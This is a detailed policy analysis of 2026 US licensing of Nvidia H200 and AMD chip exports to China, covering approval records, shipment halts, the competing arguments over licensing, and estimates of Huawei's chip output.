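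Nvidia must also show that there are enough H200s in the United States and promise not to fill the Chinese order if doing so would delay an American order for any of its advanced chips. It must certify that the order will not take up factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips for American users. That promise is hard to keep if TSMC has no spare capacity, because each wafer used for H200s could have been used for newer chips.

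Several of the licence conditions concern the buyer. Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its users. If the buyer will rent out computing power, Nvidia must list any remote users from China, Russia or six other places. The buyer needs BIS's permission to share the weights of models it trains on the chips with anyone not covered by the licence.

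Finally, before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm that their specifications match the application. The laboratory can test a sample rather than all 10,000. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. Nvidia can apply without all the certifications if it commits to submitting them before export.

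The testing requirement also gives the government a way to collect its 25 percent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must bring the chips into the United States for laboratory testing. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of chips in this class, with exceptions for those that help build up the American technology supply chain. The law firm Covington (2026) concluded that the duty would presumably apply to chips bound for China when they enter the United States. Nvidia cannot avoid the duty by shipping directly from Taiwan, because the easier review covers only exports from the United States (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

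This arrangement is legally stronger than the 15 percent deal of August 2025 because it is formally a tax on imports rather than exports, even though the chips enter the United States only to be re-exported.

In the preamble, BIS makes no finding about Chinese capability and does not mention Huawei. It comes closest when it says that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", but it states this as an aim and does not estimate what China could make without American chips. In the press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler said that controls should change as technology does and that H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

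The omission made the reported estimates harder to test. BIS issued the rule without first inviting public comments, as the Export Control Reform Act allows, so outside analysts had no formal chance to dispute the figure of a few million before the policy changed, and BIS did not have to defend it.

The rule's limits also do not depend on Huawei's output. The performance ceilings are fixed, and the volume cap rises with American purchases. If Huawei made only a tenth as many chips in 2026 as the White House reportedly expected, BIS could use its discretion to approve fewer licences, but the rule would not require it to.

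### Applications and approvals

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to release BIS's confidential licence records for H200-class chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history.

The records include a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), companies had applied since December to sell 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them on 21 applications. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the approvals for the best-known buyers, including their subsidiaries:

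| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |

The table accounts for 572,000 chips, so about 308,000 went to other applications. BIS approved 75,000 chips in seven of the nine entries, for companies as different as Tencent and the ride-hailing firm DiDi. This looks like a standard ceiling for each exporter and customer. If reviewers had estimated how many Huawei chips each buyer could get instead, they would be very unlikely to have reached the same number seven times. Press accounts of the records mention no such estimate.

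A standard ceiling would also explain why BIS approved far fewer H200s than the companies wanted. On 19 December 2025, almost four weeks before the rule, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 to Tencent alone. BIS approved 75,000, about a sixth of that.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took the overall approval rate of about one chip in four as a sign that BIS was not approving everything it received. McGuire drew the opposite conclusion from the list of buyers. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that more than 30 percent of the approved chips were for firms that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, and that McGuire questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. The Pentagon added some of those firms to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, which weakens his point a little.

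The low approval rate is weak evidence that BIS scrutinized the applications. Companies that expect BIS to cut their orders have a reason to ask for more than they need, and a fixed ceiling would produce a low rate even if nobody examined each case closely. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). BIS responded to the criticism in November by saying that several government agencies took part in its decisions.

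Under the volume cap, Nvidia and AMD can ship all 879,868 chips only if they have together supplied American customers with at least 1.76 million of the same two models. AMD accounts for at least 300,000 of the approved chips, so it would need to have shipped at least 600,000 MI325Xs in the United States. If BIS had approved every chip the companies requested, they would have needed almost 6.9 million American sales to ship them all.

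### Shipments and the halt

Every approval in the May summary was marked "Approved, not shipped". Reuters reported the same month that Commerce had cleared around ten Chinese firms but none had received an H200, as its reporters Shepardson and Freifeld later recalled.

On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports him saying that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. He also said that BIS had refused some orders and that buyers had to accept inspections, but not whether any inspections had taken place. Kessler mentioned national-security screening of buyers as well. FDD, a Washington research institute that opposes the sales, describes this screening as unspecified in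 its brief *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026).

Much of the delay came from the Chinese government, which was limiting imports of the chip. In August it let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 or so were in storage in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026, carrying Reuters reporting).

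Nvidia's accounts suggest much smaller sales. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. If an H200 costs about $25,000, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. The 600,000 reported in Hong Kong would cost $15 billion, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them as sales in that quarter. The reported stock is also slightly larger than the number Nvidia was allowed to ship, unless BIS approved many more H200s over the summer. AMD had at least 300,000 of the approvals, which left Nvidia with at most 580,000 by May.

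On 17 November Colette Kress, who was leading Nvidia after Huang's resignation the week before, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) notes that Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter. Huang was back as chief executive by early December.

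The timing of Nvidia's halt to H200 sales suggests political pressure. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that BIS had issued its rule on overseas data centres the day before the announcement, and that Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national-security policy the same day as the announcement. Weak demand is a less likely explanation, since Chinese companies had ordered far more chips than Beijing would let them import. The US government did not withdraw its permission either. When Mast released the licence records two days later, Commerce defended its approach by citing the January rule, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping despite holding some licences.

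In early December Huang was still making the argument that helped win those licences, warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argues more generally that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, provided that Americans get the most advanced chips first and can buy more of them than anyone else. Senators can ask Lutnick what the government knew about Huawei when he appears before the same committee on 17 December. He confirmed the date on the day of Huang's hearing, before the committee authorised a subpoena in case he did not appear, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen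 Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

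## Three views of what Chinese capability implies for licensing

ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast episode about the H20, pointed out that both sides of that dispute feared China would gain political influence at American expense if the United States or other countries came to rely on Chinese AI companies. The two sides disagreed about whether to deny those companies chips or keep them dependent on American ones.

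Some officials and analysts would refuse licences for advanced chips, and others would grant them. A compromise would let China buy chips slightly better than the ones it makes. Each position depends on a judgement about Chinese capability, and several people have defended more than one position.

### The case for refusing

Four prominent opponents of the sales have worked on the subject in government. McGuire helped design the chip controls, David Feith was senior director for technology at the National Security Council, Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Moolenaar chairs the House Select Committee on China. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also opposes selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment.

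Opponents of licensing argue that Chinese AI companies' greatest shortage is of computing power, which they need to train better models and run them for more users. Chinese factories cannot make enough chips to end the shortage, so Huawei will sell everything it makes whether or not BIS lets Nvidia compete. On this view, a licensed H200 adds to China's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip. Chinese companies and the Chinese military would use the extra computing power against American interests, so opponents conclude that BIS should refuse the licence.

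Apart from computing power, McGuire argues, China equals or surpasses the United States in everything AI requires, including data, researchers, algorithms and electricity. The computing power needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Chinese researchers also describe a shortage of computing power. In testimony to Congress, FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), Pottinger quoted several who had spoken at a conference at Tsinghua University that January. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, because of the gap in computing power. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said the main bottleneck was production capacity. Companies that want Beijing's permission to import chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but they also have a reason to play it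 down to reassure investors, so these statements are some evidence that the shortage is real.

The claim that Chinese factories cannot fill the gap rests on production estimates. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Moolenaar's December 2025 letter on the H200, published by the House Select Committee on China, cites a report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei priority, which suggests that capacity was scarce. China also has spare electricity, so its companies could start using additional chips quickly.

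Pottinger says the resulting harms include better nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous drones. Feith puts more weight on commercial competition. He thinks Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is the wrong measure of success, because the AI industry also includes cloud services, models and applications. Chips sold to Alibaba would help it compete with American companies in all three.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, answered both concerns in January 2026. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* quotes him as saying that the Chinese "already have access to chips" that can do military work. He also said that Chinese companies could not use H200s in data centres abroad. His first point is somewhat persuasive, because a weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than an internet company. It does little to answer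 Feith, since cloud companies compete on how much computing power they can offer.

Feith also argues that China would try to replace American chips whether or not the US refused to license them, since it came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without comparable American controls. In his view, easing the controls "would subsidize" China's effort to replace foreign chips.

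The premise most open to doubt is that nothing else would fill the gap. Feith himself cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's computing power. More recently, *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), put the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is very roughly 750,000 to a million chips. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in overseas data centres.

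Smuggling and renting chips make BIS's license refusals less effective, but a company that is refused probably can't get the same number of chips in these ways. Smuggled chips are risky to obtain, and a company short of computing power will take licensed chips as well as smuggled ones, so a refusal still leaves it with fewer chips. When BIS restricted the overseas route in November 2026, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). They would have had less reason to do so if they could easily replace the lost capacity.

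If China is so short of computing power, it is hard to explain why Beijing blocked the H20 and then held back most of the H200s. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that the refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get something better. But Beijing was still restricting H200 imports almost a year later, which is a long time for a negotiating tactic. Feith allows for other motives, including a wish to make Chinese labs rely on Huawei. That would mean Beijing is willing to accept a few years of scarcity to gain independence.

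### The case for selling

Huang and Sacks expect that China will eventually make enough good chips for itself. Until then, they argue, Chinese companies will buy from whoever can supply them. If only Huawei can, it will collect the revenue it needs to expand, and Chinese programmers will write their software for its chips. That software will make Huawei's next chip easier to sell, first in China and then abroad. Huang and Sacks conclude that refusing licenses would delay China only briefly and leave the United States with a stronger competitor. They think the United States would do better to sell China good chips and keep the best ones for Americans.

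Huang made the case in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Patel asked whether Chinese labs should have the chips to train such a model. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained it on a fairly ordinary amount of computing power, which was "abundantly available in China". He said Chinese firms could make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, because they had plenty of electricity. He added that 7-nanometre chips were essentially equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and that companies had trained most of today's models on Hopper.

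Huang said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. That is hard to reconcile with the outside estimates, but the case for selling depends on how fast Huawei grows over the next decade, not on his figure. Even if Huawei can make only a few hundred thousand chips this year, a guaranteed market would give it money and a reason to expand, and would give SMIC and CXMT a customer for any capacity they add.

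Sacks made the commercial argument in a radio interview, *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (Hewitt, 2025). He repeated his warning that Huawei would use a protected home market to expand abroad, and also stressed software. Nvidia's chips run on CUDA, a set of programming tools that developers have built on for years. China has several hundred thousand AI developers, and Sacks said they would rather stay with Nvidia but would write software for Huawei's chips if they had no choice.

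Huang thinks this matters beyond China because Chinese labs release many of their models for anyone to use. If DeepSeek optimised its models for Huawei's chips, a company in the Middle East that wanted to run them would have a reason to buy Huawei's chips too. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first. In an October 2025 television interview (transcript on Dailymotion), Sacks proposed judging the contest by global market share, and said the United States would have won if American technology had 80 percent of the world market in five years.

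They treat Nvidia's experience in China as a warning. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors had since become "giants" (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls*, 2026). In December 2025 Nvidia said that three years of "overbroad export controls" had helped America's foreign competitors, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

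The weakest part of this case is the assumption that a licence to sell will keep Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia. The Chinese government can reserve the market for Huawei whatever BIS decides. Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks told Bloomberg, "They're rejecting our chips," and added that Beijing had worked out that the sales were meant to take business from Huawei. If Beijing allows only enough imports to cover what Huawei cannot supply, Huawei loses no orders and Chinese labs get more computing power.

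Chinese officials and industry leaders have said openly that they want imports only for the time being. Pottinger quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as saying that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better".

Patel also objected that Apple and Tesla sold excellent products in China for years, yet Chinese phone and car makers still caught up. Huang answered that drivers can easily change brands, but developers can't easily change the system they have built their software on, citing the long survival of the x86 and ARM processor designs. When Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, Huang replied that this took a lot of work. Both are right, but the labs that buy the most chips can best afford that work, and the Chinese government is also pushing Chinese labs to do it.

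### The case for a sliding scale

Under a sliding scale, BIS would let China buy American chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones and would raise the limit as Chinese chips improve. Supporters agree with Huang that Chinese buyers who can get nothing useful from Nvidia will turn to Huawei, and with McGuire that Nvidia's best chips would help China too much. They argue that a slightly better chip is enough to keep buyers, because they already know Nvidia's software, and that it adds little to what they could do with Chinese chips. On this view, the United States can keep the customers without giving up its lead, as long as it can measure Chinese chips well enough to set the limit.

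Several officials have defended versions of this view. Quartz reported in July 2025 that Lutnick wanted to "keep one step ahead of what they can build". Sacks, who also makes the case for selling, said in his October interview that China would benefit too much from the latest chips but would seek independence faster if it could buy none. He therefore favoured selling a "deprecated" chip. Kratsios defended the H200 on similar grounds, calling it "suboptimal".

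The most detailed proposal came from Moolenaar, who opposed both the H20 and H200 sales. In a July 2025 letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), he argued that officials should compare the H20 with chips available in China "at a relevant scale", rather than with better American chips, as they were doing. By that standard the H20 was too good to sell, mainly because of its memory. He asked the Commerce Department to set a limit slightly above current Chinese capability.

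A month later, Moolenaar developed this into what he called a rolling technical threshold, in a second letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025). The intelligence agencies would assess China's chips and production capacity every year. BIS would then set limits on processing performance, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of links between chips. Each limit would allow at most a marginal improvement over the best chip China could make at commercial scale. The same limits would apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies. Moolenaar wanted the margin small because he thought even moderately better chips would undermine American AI developers and cloud companies.

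So he could oppose selling the H200 to China and still support a sliding scale. He differs from Lutnick and Sacks mainly in how good he thinks China's own chips are.

A slightly better chip adds little computing power only if the buyer could have bought a Chinese chip instead, so this view rests on a doubtful premise. Suppose BIS allowed chips 25 percent more powerful than the Ascend 950, whose total processing performance (TPP) is 8,000. The permitted chip would have a TPP of 10,000, or 0.63 H100-equivalents. If Huawei had already sold all its chips, a million of the permitted chips would add 630,000 H100-equivalents to China's computing power, more than two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 production. The added computing power depends on how many chips Nvidia sells as well as on how good each one is.

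Moolenaar saw this problem and warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". He proposed capping China's total computing power, from Chinese and American chips together, at 10 percent of the American total. Feith's figures suggest that this is less strict than it sounds. He puts American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s, and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. If one year's production is a fair guide to the totals, the cap would be equivalent to 689,000 B300s, and China could import roughly three to ten times as much computing power as Huawei makes. The real allowance would be smaller, because some American chips go to other countries and China already has a stock of foreign ones.

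Rhodium Group identifies another difficulty with relaxing the US limit whenever Chinese chips improve. The policy is meant to discourage investment in Chinese chips, but it would give Chinese companies an extra reason to support Huawei, because Huawei's progress would also get them better Nvidia chips.

### Which chips a sliding scale would allow

Supporters have not said how much better "slightly better" is. The examples below use a margin of 25 percent and compare chips only by TPP, which is 15,832 for the H200.

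| What the limit follows | Reference chip | Highest TPP allowed | Could Nvidia sell the H200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's most powerful chip, including chips with foreign-made dies | Ascend 910C (about 12,700) | about 15,900 | Only just |
| The best chip of Huawei's current generation | Ascend 950 (8,000) | 10,000 | No |
| The best chip that SMIC makes in very large numbers | possibly the Ascend 910B (about 6,350) | about 7,900 | No |
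| The age of the American chip, with an 18-month lag | the first Blackwells | several times the Ascend 950's | Yes |

The H200 is about twice as powerful as the Ascend 950 but only 25 percent more powerful than the 910C. Whether it counts as "slightly better" than Chinese chips therefore depends on whether the 910C is one of them. That is in question because TSMC made the dies in the 910C that analysts took apart. Moolenaar would leave the 910C out unless SMIC could produce it at scale. Even if the 910C is included, a limit of 20 percent above its performance would exclude the H200.

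If the reference is the Ascend 950, the limit won't rise for some time. McGuire notes that Huawei plans nothing more powerful than the H200 until the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027, and he expects that chip to be widely available only in 2028. The limit would then rise from 10,000 to almost 20,000 or more, and Nvidia could sell the H200, which would be well below it. Trump approved the H200 in December 2025, about two years before this version of the rule would have allowed it.

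A limit based on the number of chips China can make is harder to apply, because someone has to decide how many are enough. Suppose BIS counted a Chinese chip only once SMIC was producing a million a year. By Kessler's estimate for 2025, no Ascend came close, so the rule would have had no reference chip. Nvidia's report to the government forecast that SMIC would make several million of the older 910B by 2027, which would make the 910B the reference. McGuire explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the 910C consists of two 910B processors in one package, so a 910B has about half its TPP. The ceiling would be about 7,900, and the H200 would be twice as powerful as the rule allowed. If SMIC made a million Ascend 950s instead, the ceiling would be 10,000.

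Production numbers could also be a reason to raise the limit. Huang argues that Chinese companies can link many weak chips together. If he is right, a large supply of 910Bs is a reason to let Nvidia sell something better. Supporters of the sliding scale have to decide whether to compare single chips or whole systems. The officials who approved the H200 reportedly relied on a comparison of systems.

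A licensing rule that keeps China a fixed number of years behind takes no account of the chips China can make. Under the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned in 2022, the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead. The Trump administration partly revived the idea when it justified the H200 sales by saying that the chip was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest, according to Advisor Perspectives. If BIS made that a rule and allowed every chip to be sold to China 18 months after its release, Nvidia could already sell China the first Blackwells, which it was producing in large numbers in 2025. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip in late 2027 to be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's best, and under the same rule Chinese buyers could get that Nvidia chip in 2029.

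A fixed lag and a limit based on Huawei's chips would allow much the same products if Huawei stayed a constant distance behind. In June 2025 Sacks said Nvidia was one and a half to two years ahead, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition with China*. On TPP alone, Huawei is much further behind. Nvidia began shipping the H100, which has the same TPP as the H200, in 2022, and Huawei doesn't plan to exceed that TPP until late 2027, five years later. Sacks may have been thinking of complete systems or of the 910C, which comes closer.

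Memory bandwidth further complicates the choice of reference chip. The H20 has a TPP of only 2,368, far below every ceiling in the table, but a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Moolenaar's rule would set a separate limit for memory bandwidth. That limit would be 2 terabytes per second if the reference were the Ascend 950PR, which would rule out the H20, and 5 if it were the 950DT, which would allow it. The Wire China reported that Huawei put the 950PR on sale in March 2026 and planned to launch another version later in the year. Once Huawei could make enough of the new version, BIS would have to allow the H20 soon after refusing it.

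Sacks conceded to Hewitt that the line between leading and lagging chips is "always going to be up for debate". Nvidia already argues that Huawei's chips are excellent, and its opponents argue that they are poor. Both would have more reason to do so under a sliding scale, because the official assessment of Huawei's chips would directly determine what Nvidia could sell.

### Why better production estimates would not settle the argument

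McGuire and Huang could accept the same figure for Huawei's output and still disagree about the H200. Huang told Patel that the United States had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else in the world. The remark was loose, but it implies a gap about as wide as the one Feith describes when he estimates Huawei's production at 1 to 2 percent of America's. Feith concludes that the United States should protect its advantage, while Huang concludes that the advantage is large enough to allow sales.

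McGuire and Huang differ partly because they compare China's computing power with different things. McGuire compares it with American computing power and with Chinese demand. He calculates that even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, it would produce only 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, so Chinese companies would still not have enough. Huang compares it with the amount a dangerous model requires, which he thinks China passed some time ago. A higher production estimate would therefore not persuade McGuire to support sales to China, and Huang would probably still favor them even if the estimate were lower.

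Patel and Huang also look at different periods. Patel suggested that the next few years might be critical, because American labs could build models like Mythos first and give companies time to fix their software before China had the same capability. On that view, even a temporary chip shortage in China is very useful. Huang replied that if these years were critical, it was even more important for the world's AI models to be built on American technology. He was concerned with which chips developers would still be using long afterwards.

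Near the end of the exchange, Patel said that any additional computing power would help China train better models. Huang asked him to acknowledge in return that any additional sale would benefit the American technology industry. Both can be true of the same H200, so an official deciding whether to license it has to know how large each effect is and judge which matters more.

Kok and colleagues report that the November restrictions on overseas data centres are likely to slow the development of Chinese models and are also pushing companies towards Chinese chips. McGuire can cite the expected slowdown as support for his position, and Huang can cite Huawei's new customers.

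### The factual questions that divide the three views

The most immediate question is how many chips China can make relative to demand from its companies, because that determines whether a licensed H200 adds to China's computing power or mostly replaces a Huawei chip. A sliding scale works best when Chinese chips are plentiful, because buyers can then use those instead, and a slightly better American chip gives them only a slight advantage.

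The answer depends on how well Chinese chips perform in practice. If Chinese labs can train leading models on large clusters of Ascends, then Huang is right that weak chips are adequate in sufficient numbers, and BIS would have to set a sliding limit higher than one based on TPP alone. If the clusters fail often or the software wastes much of their computing power, a million Ascends will deliver less than their specifications imply.

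It is also unclear what limits Huawei's growth. If Huawei mainly lacks customers and revenue, Nvidia's sales could slow it down, as Sacks argues. If it mainly lacks chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, it will make the same number of chips whether or not Nvidia competes, at least for the next few years. In that case, the sales would increase China's computing power without doing much to hold back its chip industry. They could still affect developers, since a programmer might keep using CUDA even while Huawei sells every chip it makes.

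To know how much refusing a license achieves, officials would need to compare the chips requested with what Chinese companies would otherwise make, smuggle or rent. Ten thousand H200s would add little for a company that already has several hundred thousand comparable chips, but 75,000 could greatly increase a smaller company's computing power.

Huang and Feith also disagree about what the Chinese market is worth to the United States. Huang expects the sales to strengthen American chip companies, while Feith expects them to make American cloud and AI companies lose business elsewhere. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to other customers, giving up China costs it little revenue for now, and the case for selling depends mostly on keeping Chinese developers on American chips.

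## How many AI chips China can make

Outside analysts cannot count Huawei's chips directly, so they estimate the number from what its suppliers can produce. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 1 million chips, and those for 2026 range from about 250,000 to the "few million" that White House officials reportedly expected. The estimates differ partly because they count different things, such as dies or finished chips. Much of the rest of the difference comes from assumptions about one component, high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

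### From wafers to finished chips

The calculation starts with wafers, the discs of silicon on which a factory prints its dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a model published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If SMIC used 10,000 of those a month for the Ascend 910C, that would be 120,000 wafers a year.

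A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across. It has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, the size of those in the 910C, so 120,000 wafers carry 9.6 million dies. Most of them will not work, because yield falls exponentially as dies get bigger:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor. If 70 percent of those processors work, the same defect density would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The formula gives a yield of about 18 percent for a 910C die. That is close to the roughly 20 percent yield given in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*, an article about another Chinese chip designer that uses SMIC.

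At an 18 percent yield, SMIC gets 1.7 million good dies from the year's wafers. Each 910C needs two, so that is enough for 850,000 chips. Some chips fail when the manufacturer joins the dies and memory in a package. If 80 percent survive, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei has enough dies for 680,000 working chips.

Huawei also needs eight stacks of HBM for each chip. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 packages, of which 200,000 would work. Because HBM is scarcer than dies in this example, Huawei makes only 200,000 chips and leaves most of its good dies in storage.

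| Change to the example | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 680,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Twice as many wafers | 1,360,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Half as many defects | 1,620,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Twice as much HBM | 680,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Four times as much HBM | 680,000 | 800,000 | 680,000 |

The estimate therefore depends most on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Extra wafers and better yields won't increase the number of AI chips Huawei can make until it has more than three times as much HBM, so an estimate based only on SMIC's production will be several times too high.

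If memory were plentiful, yield would matter most. Patel and colleagues calculated that without the HBM limit Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, which would take 10 million good dies. At the example's yield of 18 percent, SMIC would have to use nearly all of its 60,000 advanced wafers a month for Ascends. In their baseline, Patel and colleagues give Ascend at most 20,000 wafers a month, and SMIC would need a yield of more than 50 percent to get 10 million good dies from those.

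The same formula shows how much Huawei gained by switching to smaller dies. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, the size used in the Ascend 950. At the same defect density, 35 percent of them work, so SMIC gets 50 good dies instead of 14. Each Ascend 950 has less processing power than a 910C, but the wafer produces more than twice as much computing power in total.

It is uncertain whether SMIC's yields are that good. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found that SMIC could make a production-quality phone processor on its newest process, N+3. But TechInsights expected low yields on much larger AI dies and doubted that the process would be viable for them. Epoch AI believes Huawei is using N+3 for the Ascend 950.

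Estimates of China's annual chip output also depend on when wafers are made and how long they take to become chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan's estimate that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC starts in June becomes a chip the following year. Epoch AI allows five months for memory wafers and treats forecasts of CXMT's capacity as the rate CXMT reaches in December, not its average for the year. Together, these two assumptions reduce Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

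### The published estimates

| Year | Source | Date | Method | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS | June 2025 | Official assessment, method unpublished | Ascend production capacity | At most 200,000 |
| 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans, in McGuire | December 2025 | Company plans | AI chips | 300,000–400,000 |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis, in McGuire | December 2025 | Factory model | Dies | Up to 1.5 million |
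| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Model of wafers, dies and HBM | Finished chips | 805,000 |
| 2025 | Nvidia's report, in The Wire China | 2025 | Compilation of outside estimates | Chips sold | 1 million |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 2026 | Estimate made after the year ended | Finished chips | 800,000 |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | The same model, CXMT memory only | Finished 910Cs | 250,000–300,000 |
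| 2026 | White House officials, in a letter from the House Select Committee on China | December 2025 | Unpublished | 910C production capacity | "A few million" |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 2026 | Sum of Huawei's memory sources | Finished chips | 1.5 million |
| 2026 | Institute for Progress, in Feith | June 2026 | Computing power of Huawei's output | Nvidia B300-equivalents | 62,000–160,000 |

Die counts are easy to misread as chip counts. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei planned to raise its output to as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, including dies already in its inventory. At two dies per chip, that is 800,000 chips, or 640,000 after packaging losses, so counting each die as a chip would more than double the estimate. The 640,000 figure is close to the 600,000 910Cs that Huawei was reportedly preparing to make.

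One widely repeated figure also seems to have the wrong year. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 because of the memory shortage. In the SemiAnalysis article, Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, assuming Huawei has only CXMT's memory. Their figure for 2025 is 805,000, and they call the reported 200,000 "significantly off the mark". With the year corrected, SemiAnalysis no longer supports Kessler's position, because its 2025 estimate is almost the same as Epoch AI's and not far below the million in Nvidia's report.

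Kessler may have left out chips made with stockpiled foreign dies, since Colaco reports that he spoke of "production capacity". But he didn't say he was leaving them out, and a member of Congress who heard him would reasonably have taken 200,000 as the number of Ascends that Chinese companies could buy that year.

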